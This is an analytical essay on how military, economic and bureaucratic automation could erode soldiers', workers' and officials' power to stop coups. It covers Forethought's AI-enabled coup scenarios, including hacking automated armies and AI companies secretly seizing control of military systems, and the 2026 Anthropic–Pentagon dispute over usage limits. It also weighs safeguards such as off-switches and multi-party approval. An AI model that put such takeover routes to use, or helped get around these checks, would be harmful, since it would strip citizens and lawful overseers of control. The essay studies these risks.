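A democracy may seem unlikely to buy an army that obeys one man. Forethought also thinks machines would not be slavishly loyal by default, and expects pressure to make military AI follow the law. Davidson told AXRP that a real military would use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. An AI company might find it very hard to take control of them all in secret, particularly with military contractors and security services looking for flaws.

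These obstacles matter less to a head of state, who can ask for control openly. In many countries he is already commander-in-chief, and nobody expects existing drones to check whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks US law as written might permit robots that simply obey the president, although this would defeat the evident purpose of the Constitution. The president's case would be stronger if war seemed close, because he could argue that any safeguard would cause delay.

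Forethought also gives an example in which nobody plans a coup beforehand. Engineers train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle what it should do when the two conflict. A rule for this would be hard to write. The officers in Seoul had to judge during the crisis whether the president or the Assembly was acting lawfully. People may be unwilling to let a machine make that judgement, but if it doesn't, it will obey whoever is entitled to give it orders.

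Forethought describes two further routes to a coup, in which plotters hack an automated army or secretly build their own. Both would require the plotters to have far better AI than anyone else, so they are more speculative than a coup in which a president obtains obedience by asking for it.

Machines that obey the head of state would make it harder for generals to overthrow a president and easier for a president to carry out a self-coup. If the army in Algeria in 1961 had consisted of machines that answered to de Gaulle, General Challe could not have used it. But machines that answered to Yoon would have carried out his orders in 2024. This change would leave most established democracies worse off because, as Davidson points out, they have held up well against military coups but less well against leaders who remove the limits on their own power.

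Companies might refuse to supply enforcement machines, and the AI systems might refuse some orders, but neither would be a refusal by soldiers or commanders.

### What armies and police use in late 2026

Automation can help people find targets, let fewer people do the fighting, or replace them entirely. Armed forces already do the first two.

| Type of automation | State in late 2026 | Whom plotters would still need |
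|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and targeting aids | In wide use | Everyone who carries out the orders |
| Armed or supply vehicles that need fewer people | In large-scale use in Ukraine, on trial in the United States | Operators, mechanics and usually infantry |
| Full replacement of soldiers | Isolated attempts and stated goals | Whoever commands the machines and keeps them running |

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an American-led exercise in Morocco in May, in which staff used Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for military intelligence. An officer said that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person still approved the target and ordered the strike, and dozens of people worked in the operations centre. He also said systems that can decide on their own when to fire already exist, but he would not say whether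 anyone had used them in a real operation.

Aids like these leave everyone free to refuse but give them less time to do it. When a decision takes three minutes, officers have fewer chances to stall the way the air controllers in Seoul did.

Surveillance would also help plotters find the people they want to arrest. Destroying membership lists, as Spanish parties and unions did in 1981, would do little to protect members if the state could reconstruct the lists from telephone and payment records. The same tools could expose a military conspiracy early, so they mainly help whoever controls the government before the coup begins.

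Police have automated surveillance much further than the use of force. Many forces use face recognition, number-plate readers and drones, but armed robots are rare, so a government that wants to clear a square in 2026 still has to send officers. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive attached to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's elected supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

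Ukraine has gone furthest in using machines to expose fewer soldiers to danger. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. In Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive that ended the same month, remote-controlled vehicles with machine guns and grenade launchers attacked Russian positions before small groups of elite troops moved in (The Straits Times, *Operation Vivaldi*). Ryan (2026) stresses in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that the robots supported the infantry and other arms without replacing them.

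Most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, as two retired US Army leaders write in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), but this is beginning to change. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that a vehicle drove itself nearly 20 kilometres on a mission. The claim comes from the regiment that carried out the mission, and its soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand.

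The American programmes are at an earlier stage. The army decided in October to set up a command for autonomous systems and wants to field several kinds by fiscal year 2028. That month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested four vehicles that navigated without GPS and searched for enemy positions. When one found a suspicious box, a human operator decided to launch a simulated missile at it, according to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*. 24 Канал's *Від розвідки до вогню* describes an order for 14 four-legged robots for trials. The robots can carry grenade launchers or shotguns, and a single operator controls the system with a handheld device.

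Self-driving supply vehicles may matter more for refusal than armed robots, which get the most attention. A lorry driver can get lost, break down or fail to turn up, and headquarters cannot easily tell whether he did it on purpose. A self-driving vehicle removes this quiet way of refusing, although someone still has to load and repair it.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports the closest approach to fully replacing soldiers with machines. Russian drones defeated the 28 robots, but Axe thinks the loss will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. If the 28 were like most Ukrainian ground robots, they still had human operators behind the front. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, announced that he wanted a humanoid robot in combat within six months and a Russian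 position taken without infantry within a year, according to *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) in YAC News, a little-known outlet.

Machines face a much harder test at the front in Ukraine than they would in a capital city. Russian forces have drones and jammers, while the people outside the National Assembly in Seoul had neither. Plotters would need machines that can survive a battle if loyal army units resisted, but much cruder ones might be enough against a crowd.

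### How many soldiers have to refuse

Suppose an army has 10,000 soldiers and 6,000 of them refuse to take part in a coup. The plotters are left with 4,000. If they need 7,000, the coup fails, but if they need only 2,000, they have twice as many as they need. In general, refusal leaves the plotters short when

*R* > *N* − *M*,

where *N* is the size of the army, *M* the number of soldiers the coup needs and *R* the number who refuse.

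| Soldiers the coup needs | Refusals needed to stop it | Result if 6,000 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3,001 | Fails |
| 4,000 | 6,001 | Just enough soldiers |
| 2,000 | 8,001 | More than enough |
| 200 | 9,801 | More than enough |

Machines could move a country down this table without anyone becoming more willing to join a coup. If one soldier with robots can do the work of three and a half soldiers without them, a coup that used to need 7,000 soldiers would need only 2,000.

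This assumes that the army still has 10,000 soldiers. If it uses the robots to cut its staff in the same proportion, it will have about 2,860. When 60 per cent of those refuse, the plotters are left with about 1,140, well short of the 2,000 they need, so the coup fails as before. The outcome depends on the share of the army that the plotters need. Labour-saving machines weaken refusal most when an army adds them and keeps its soldiers, because the plotters can then choose the most willing from a large pool.

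A very small force has another weakness as a check on plotters. Suppose each soldier independently refuses with probability 0.6, and the plotters need 70 per cent to comply. In an army of 10,000, about 6,000 will refuse, and the plotters have practically no chance. With ten operators, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least seven will comply. The plotters can improve these odds by choosing the operators, since ten people are far easier to vet than 10,000.

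The calculation also leaves out the possibility that soldiers who refuse might defend the government. If several thousand armed soldiers did so, the plotters would need more than their original 2,000. Human soldiers' refusal therefore keeps some of its value in a partly automated army, provided that they have their own weapons and are willing to use them against the plotters' machines.

### How many commanders have to agree

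Commanders' refusal depends less on troop numbers than on who must consent. Suppose a coup needs the consent of three commanders, each of whom refuses with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 66 per cent. If one commander controls all the machines, the chance of refusal falls to 30 per cent.

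| Arrangement | Chance that refusal stops the coup |
|---|---|
| One commander | 30% |
| Three commanders, all of whom must agree | 66% |
| Three commanders, any two of whom are enough | 22% |
| Three commanders, any one of whom is enough | 3% |
| All three must agree, but the leader can replace each refuser once | 25% |
| All three must agree, but the leader picked them for loyalty and each refuses with probability 0.05 | 14% |

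Dividing control among several commanders can make a coup more likely. If an army splits its robots among three generals and each has enough for a coup, a plotter has to persuade only one of them. Dividing control makes a country safer if all three must approve any large operation, or if none has enough robots to carry out a coup alone.

A leader can also weaken the veto by choosing or replacing the people who hold it. A single commander picked for loyalty, who refuses with probability 0.05, offers almost no protection. The calculation for replacements assumes that each new commander is as likely to refuse as the last. This overstates the protection, because a leader who has just dismissed someone for refusing will look for a replacement who won't.

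The 66 per cent figure also depends on the commanders deciding independently, which real commanders rarely do. They hear the same news and legal arguments, the same leader may have appointed them, and they watch one another. Suppose a plan is equally likely to look lawful or plainly illegal to all three. Each refuses with probability 0.1 if it looks lawful and 0.5 if it looks illegal. Each still refuses 30 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one refuses falls to about 57 per cent. If the commanders always make the same choice, it falls to 30 per cent, the same as with one commander.

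Bolsonaro's three service chiefs did not decide independently either, and some of their vetoes carried more weight than others. A plotter who knows how commanders influence one another can approach the most loyal commander first, then tell the others that this commander has agreed. Commanders would be more independent if different institutions appointed them and each had his own legal advice.

To keep several people in control of autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several senior officials to approve orders to large groups of them, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. This would make the weapons less reliable in wartime. If each of three commanders independently blocks 5 per cent of lawful orders by mistake, together they block about 14 per cent. An enemy could also paralyse the force by killing one of them.

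Alternatively, a country could keep the existing chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines. To use a large force, a coup plotter would then need many captains and lieutenants to pass on his orders. This would preserve something close to rank-and-file refusal even if no ordinary soldiers were left, but only if the plotter could not send orders to the machines directly.

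Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could turn the whole force against the government, and giving people a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Several suppliers would help little if they all used AI from the same developer. The off-switch would let whoever holds it stop the machines, but a plotter who seized it could disable the forces defending the government.

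## What remains of the strike when machines do the work

Soldiers could occupy a Berlin power station in March 1920, but few of them knew how to run it. The strikers had leverage because the city could not function for long without them. Automation reduces that leverage even if workers are just as willing to strike, though much more in some services than others. A strike today would still stop most trains, but electricity and water might keep running for longer than a coup lasts. Office work may be easier to automate than physical work, so officials could lose their leverage before manual workers do.

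### What gives a strike force

A strike puts pressure on plotters if they need the work soon, they cannot easily replace the workers, and enough workers stop at once. Most coups succeed or fail within days, so even a complete strike by teachers or builders would barely trouble the plotters, who could leave that work undone for a month.

The numbers work as they do for soldiers who refuse, except that plotters may also find replacements. Suppose a service employs *N* people and needs at least *M* to keep going, and the plotters can supply *S* trained replacements. A strike by *R* people stops the service when

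*R* > *N* + *S* − *M*.

| Situation | Staff | Minimum needed | Replacements | Strikers needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 401 |
| The plotters have strike-breakers | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 601 |
| Machines reduce the minimum | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 901 |
| The operator then cuts its staff | 150 | 100 | 0 | 51 |
| The plotters also have strike-breakers | 150 | 100 | 100 | More than the whole staff |

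When the workforce is small, fewer strikers can stop a service, but the plotters can also replace them more easily. Stopping the service takes 51 people in the fourth row, down from 401. In the last row, the plotters need only 100 strike-breakers to defeat a strike by the whole workforce, compared with 600 in the first row.

This covers only the work that a strike stops. A strike can also persuade officers that a coup is losing, and it may do so even if machines keep the work going.

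### Berlin's services today

In 1920 the strike shut down Berlin's telephone exchanges, as Schneider notes, because operators had to connect most calls by hand. Automatic switches have since replaced the operators, so in the same strike today, calls would still go through until some equipment failed. Automation has changed the other services to very different degrees.

| Service | How far it could run without its usual staff today | Who could still stop it |
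|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Many plants run with few people on site, perhaps for days or weeks if nothing serious breaks | Control-room engineers, repair crews |
| Water | Pumps and treatment are largely automatic, so probably for days | Repair crews, chemical suppliers |
| Railways | Some underground lines run without drivers, but most main-line trains cannot | Drivers, signallers |
| Printing | Plotters can reach the public online without any printers | Staff of networks and websites |
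| Banking | Routine payments need almost nobody, but unusual ones usually need approval | People entitled to approve payments |
| Ministry clerks | Software can draft, copy and file, but it cannot make a decree lawful | Officials with legal authority |

These estimates are rough and would vary a good deal between cities. An old waterworks may need someone on every shift, and a nuclear power station cannot safely do without its operators.

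Automated machines still need maintenance, but this would give workers less leverage against a coup than in a pay dispute, which can last for months. A water company can postpone most repairs for a week, and by then the plotters may have won. Maintenance crews would have much leverage only if something important broke during the coup, or if they had the skills to keep anyone else from repairing it.

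Engineers who balance supply and demand on the electricity grid are in a stronger position, because someone has to watch the grid all the time. But each control room has only a few of them, so plotters could guard them more easily than they could have guarded all the stokers in Berlin.

A transport strike would also keep fewer people in other jobs from working. When the trams stopped in 1920, many clerks could not get to work, whether or not they supported the strike. Today many clerks could work from home, and an office might keep running with hardly anyone in the building.

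### The Technische Nothilfe

Kapp, too, had some replacements for striking workers. Students and schoolchildren kept the lights on in western Berlin as part of the Technische Nothilfe ("technical emergency aid"), which the elected government had set up the year before to break strikes. Käthe Kollwitz uses that name for the service in the German text of her diary on German History in Documents and Images.

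*The Technische Nothilfe in the Weimar Republic*, an online history by Andreas Linhardt, traces the service to January 1919. A few strikers could then cut off a whole city's gas, water and electricity, and sending troops did no good because they could not run the plants. Otto Lummitzsch, an architect and reserve officer, proposed a detachment of soldiers with technical training. By July it had 1,100 men in Berlin, too few to deal with several strikes at once, so he added volunteers he could call up when needed. Students at technical universities formed some of the first local groups.

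Gustav Noske, the defence minister, was the service's main political sponsor, and many workers called its volunteers "Noske's dogs". In November 1919 the government moved the service to the interior ministry to protect it from the Treaty of Versailles's limits on the army.

Four months later, in many places, the service worked for the putschists who had driven Noske out of Berlin. The union of machinists and stokers, whose members had the most to lose from strike-breaking, wrote memoranda about the service's conduct during the putsch. Archivportal-D, a portal to German archives, lists these memoranda. The volunteers did not save Kapp because, although they could light some districts, they could not replace most of the other strikers.

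The service grew much stronger afterwards. When railway officials struck in February 1922, its skilled volunteers had an emergency rail service running across the northern half of Germany within a few days. In November 1923 it found enough printers to produce the new currency during a strike at the state printing works. Membership peaked at 441,772 in 1924–25. With an organisation of that size and skill behind Kapp, the strike would probably have taken longer to hurt him, and officials waiting to see who would win might have started to cooperate.

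However, the volunteers could also have refused. Most were middle class and few were trade unionists, so they were more willing than most people to work against a strike, but someone still had to persuade them to turn out for Kapp.

Governments kept the service after the putsch because they wanted protection from ordinary strikes. The unions demanded its abolition in 1925, and in 1928 the Social Democratic interior minister announced he would dissolve it, but conservative parties in his coalition stopped him. A government that automates its power stations or railways may likewise only want to keep them running during pay disputes. If plotters then seize the government, they get the same protection without having to persuade any volunteers.

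### The air traffic controllers of 1981

The strike by American air traffic controllers is a harder test, because their skills took years to learn. On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of a workforce of 17,272 walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan ordered them back within 48 hours and dismissed those who stayed out.

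The striking controllers had good reason to think they could not be beaten. Some 14,000 commercial flights a day carried 800,000 passengers, and hospitals, banks and factories relied on air freight. According to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, they expected that grounding these flights would strengthen their position. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their employer, had a contingency plan. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers kept the system running.

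The NTSB found that, with two thirds of its staff gone, the air traffic control system could still handle between 75 and 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedules, so the country depended much less on these particular controllers than on air traffic control itself.

Replacing the strikers was difficult, and in some ways it never fully worked. *Aviation Safety* (1986), by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, reports that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400 and had recovered only to about 9,300 four years later. Before the strike, controllers took four to five years on average to qualify. The government relaxed its rules to halve that time, but about half of the recruits failed or withdrew. By 1985 traffic had reached record levels, and safety experts the auditors consulted concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike.

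A government that expects to be in office for years can put up with a slow recovery, but plotters do not need to recover at all if they can get through the first week. During that week, only people who could already do the strikers' jobs would matter. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that 1,763 people in New York City applied for the strikers' jobs in the first five hours. No applicant without prior training could have guided an aircraft that month.

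Plotters would have a much harder time than Reagan did finding experienced replacements. He faced a strike in only one occupation, not in nearly all of them as Kapp did. Reagan was also the lawful president, and about half of his emergency staff were supervisors who stayed at their posts. In a coup, supervisors might refuse along with everyone else, as many senior officials did in Berlin.

AI could remove much of this difficulty. Once a system can do a job, its operators can copy it to as many sites as they have computers for, without waiting years for each copy to qualify. It would still need testing and connections to the equipment, so plotters could not use it on the first night unless a railway or power company had already installed it to save money.

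Replacing people can also give the replacements a reason to oppose those who refused. In a later GAO survey, about 60 per cent of the controllers, supervisors and staff then at work opposed rehiring any of the dismissed strikers, as did 85 per cent of facility managers.

### Whether the state would still need its people

Automation may also matter before any coup begins. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over their governments even if no one plans to take it from them. The part of their argument that concerns the state runs as follows:

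1. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and the administration.
2. This need makes governments respond to citizens, over and above the effect of elections.
3. AI could do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue.
4. Governments would then have less reason to respond to citizens, and it would cost them less to take rights away.

The second step rests partly on the historian Charles Tilly, who connected the growth of responsive states with rulers' need for soldiers and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may influence governments more than voting does, though people rarely notice it because it has always been there. They expect unions to lose leverage once employers can turn to AI workers. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

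If they are right, a coup would become more attractive as well as harder to stop. A general strike makes a country less valuable to seize, but an automated economy would keep running and generating tax revenue for whoever captured it.

If machines do the work, people could even come to depend on the state for their income. Workers who strike give up their wages but withhold something valuable. People living on state payments would have no work to withhold, and whoever controls the treasury could stop the payments. They could still demonstrate, but they would need to be braver than most strikers.

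Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue do not need to tax a productive population, and many neglect their people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and economists call the pattern a "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies.

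### What the oil states suggest

The comparison with oil states supports the argument less well than its advocates sometimes suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that earn most of their income from oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty.

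The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both countries earned a little over 8,000 dollars a year per head from natural resources, and each had the same autocratic ruler for decades. In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born in Oman died young, and by 2010 only 9 did. In Equatorial Guinea the number fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced, arguing that rulers who feared a revolt spent money on their people even though they did not need their taxes.

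A government's fear of its people can therefore partly replace its need for their work. A government that no longer needs workers may still treat them well if it depends on soldiers who might refuse to shoot them, so automating enforcement matters more to the argument than automating work. Drago and Laine accept that revolts have sometimes forced rulers to share their wealth, but they doubt that a revolt would succeed in this against a government with advanced surveillance and cheap drones.

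Norway is a different kind of exception. It gets roughly 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Other established democracies would also have strong institutions before AI took over much of the work. They also have some time. Company taxes supplied only about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so these states still depend on people with jobs.

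Another objection is that the argument assumes AI will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related scenario. If AI disrupts the economy as badly as they fear, it may also disrupt the investment that pays for better AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

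Consumers and owners might keep some leverage after workers had lost theirs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. But households can hardly stop buying food, and a boycott of anything else would take months to hurt plotters. Owners could act faster, because a few of them may control the power stations and computers that plotters need. Their refusal would be elite defection, and it would not restore workers' leverage.

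### How much work machines had taken over by late 2026

The best American figures on AI use by businesses come from a Census Bureau survey, sent out every two weeks, that asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of businesses had used it, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts the results up to 9 August, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

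Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Individuals report even higher use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41 per cent of respondents used generative AI for work.

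Part of the apparent jump in AI use from earlier years comes from a broader survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve 2026).

None of these figures measures how many workers a firm could do without. A company counts as an AI user even if only one accountant has asked a chatbot to check a letter. A firm could use AI in every department and still close if its staff walked out. The figures are better evidence of where AI might start to replace workers than of how far it has done so.

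Automation seems likely to begin in offices, judging by where businesses use AI now. In North Carolina, information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin, while agriculture, transport and construction lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Transport workers did much of the damage to Kapp's coup, and their strike would probably keep its force longer than most. But a service that uses little AI may still need few people. Power and water companies, for example, automated much of their work with simpler control systems long before anyone used AI for it.

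The Census survey leaves out government offices, so it is only indirect evidence of what might happen in ministries. Much of the work in ministries resembles that of the businesses that use AI most, but secrecy rules, old computer systems and strong job protection for staff may slow the adoption of AI there.

### Officials and clerks

Losing officials' ability to refuse orders could be more serious than losing the strike, because officials can refuse on the first morning of a coup, as they did in the Kapp Putsch of 1920. Johannes Erger, whose history of the putsch long shaped opinion in West Germany, thought that the officials' refusal and delay did the most to defeat it and that the strike alone would have been too weak. He probably undervalued the strike, but his view is a reason not to treat office work as a minor part of people's power to stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

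Officials can withhold their labour or their authority, and automation affects these differently. The plotters lacked labour when Kapp's daughter could not find a typist for the manifesto. An AI system could now draft it in seconds, and she could publish it without a printer. Software could also find and copy files that clerks would once have hidden, as clerks in Algiers did. Officials would also find it harder to stall, because a computer system can record where a document has stopped.

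The Reichsbank withheld authority when its cashier rejected Kapp's signature. A payment system that requires the right electronic approval could block a payment just as firmly, however many soldiers were in the room. But it would not check whether the person giving the approval was a usurper, so the payment would go through if plotters forced an authorised official to approve it or got their own man authorised.

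This matters most in a self-coup. Kapp had no lawful way to appoint anyone, whereas a sitting president may be able to replace a finance minister in an afternoon. The software would accept the new minister's approvals as valid. A cashier might have noticed that the old minister had just refused and wondered why.

Kulveit and colleagues list reasons for governments to automate their offices. AI systems work around the clock, apply rules consistently and cost less in the long run. They also do not build up power of their own or "challenge authority based on personal convictions". That may appeal to a minister tired of obstruction, but Arnold Brecht acted on such a conviction when he refused to work for Kapp.

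The order in which governments automate these jobs would affect which kinds of refusal remain possible. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies will replace staff from the bottom up, first freezing entry-level hiring and then laying off people at progressively higher levels. If ministries did the same, typists and clerks would go first and undersecretaries last. The lack of signatures hurt Kapp more than the lack of a typist, so this order would preserve the more important kind of refusal for longer.

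But the undersecretaries also relied on the people below them. If Kapp had dismissed all the undersecretaries, he would have needed deputies willing to sign and staff willing to work for those deputies. In an automated ministry, he would need only the deputies. A few dozen loyal appointees could keep running an office that once needed the consent of thousands, provided courts, banks and local governments accepted their decisions.

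## Refusal by AI companies, operators and AI systems

A government that automates its ministries and army still needs a company to supply the AI, engineers to build and run it, and the AI itself to carry out orders. If clerks and soldiers can no longer stop a coup, any of these three might stop it by refusing. The best evidence is about companies, because in 2026 one of them refused a demand from the US government and both sides had to explain themselves in court. Nobody was attempting a coup, but the dispute shows what an AI supplier can withhold and what may happen to it if it refuses.

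### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms of use for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Coup plotters could use mass surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons in place of soldiers.

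Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each exception. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights, and to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. The second objection would no longer apply once models became reliable enough, which is also when such weapons would be most useful to plotters.

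At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

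Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belonged to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

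The department had some evidence for its accusation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But if officers have to call a company before an operation can go ahead, the company has a veto over it.

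### Two courts

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against the company, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

| Question | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
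|---|---|---|
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, under the other law |
| Can Anthropic influence the model? | Not once the military has installed it | Yes, through training and new versions |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion from defence work upheld |

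The disagreement most relevant to refusal is over how much influence Anthropic has on the model. Lin found that an installed model does not change, and that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks it, alter it or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals judges looked at an earlier stage and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The two findings are compatible if a supplier has a great deal of influence before delivery and almost none afterwards.

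The majority also held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

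In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

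### What a supplier's refusal is worth

A coup usually lasts days, and a company cannot withdraw a model that already runs on the military's own computers. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports, and gave itself six months to remove the model. Losing Claude immediately might have hurt the military. Anthropic had no way to withdraw it immediately and did not want to, since Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition.

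A company that runs the model on its own servers has more leverage, because it can cut off a customer within minutes. Plotters could send soldiers to the data centre, but they would then need engineers willing to switch the service back on.

Plotters could also turn to another supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

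As with commanders, much depends on whether plotters need one supplier or all of them. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *p*, refusal stops the plotters with probability *pⁿ* in the first case and 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* in the second. With *p* at 0.5, the results are:

| Number of suppliers | Any one is enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 88% |
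| 8 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Competition among suppliers therefore makes it easier for a government to get round a refusal. But competition also helps guard against coups by the leaders of AI companies, whom Forethought counts among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A country could guard against both dangers by buying different essential parts from different companies, but then any one of those companies could paralyse its army.

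Refusing can be expensive. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could afford this because its stock market listing in November raised a record 81.3 billion dollars. A small firm that depended on defence contracts would have much more to lose.

Many people also object to a company having such a veto at all. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but may not embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". I think this is a good objection, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

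However, the objection covers only lawful operations. An "any lawful use" clause does not oblige a company to help with a coup, but in a self-coup the president would insist that his orders were lawful, as Yoon did. A company that had given up its other limits would have to dispute the legality of operations it could not see.

### The people who build and run the systems

Executives depend on engineers who are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But these employees were supporting their boss, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many owned shares that would have lost value. We can infer little from their success about what they would do if their boss were trying to seize power.

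In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that at the time used AI to analyse drone footage. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies and still uses Maven.

In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in support of their competitor Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter that July is further evidence that AI workers can speak collectively. Such statements show engineers that others share their view, which they would need to know before risking their jobs. But filing a brief or signing a letter is not a refusal to work, and Google reached its agreement on classified systems within two months of the brief.

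Engineers who build AI can do more to stop a coup before it starts than during it. They can refuse to build a model that obeys one person, or tell the public about such a model. During the coup, plotters would depend more on the technicians who keep the computers running, issue the passwords and connect the model to weapons or payment systems. Many of these technicians would be soldiers or military contractors, and there might be so few that the plotters could choose them in advance.

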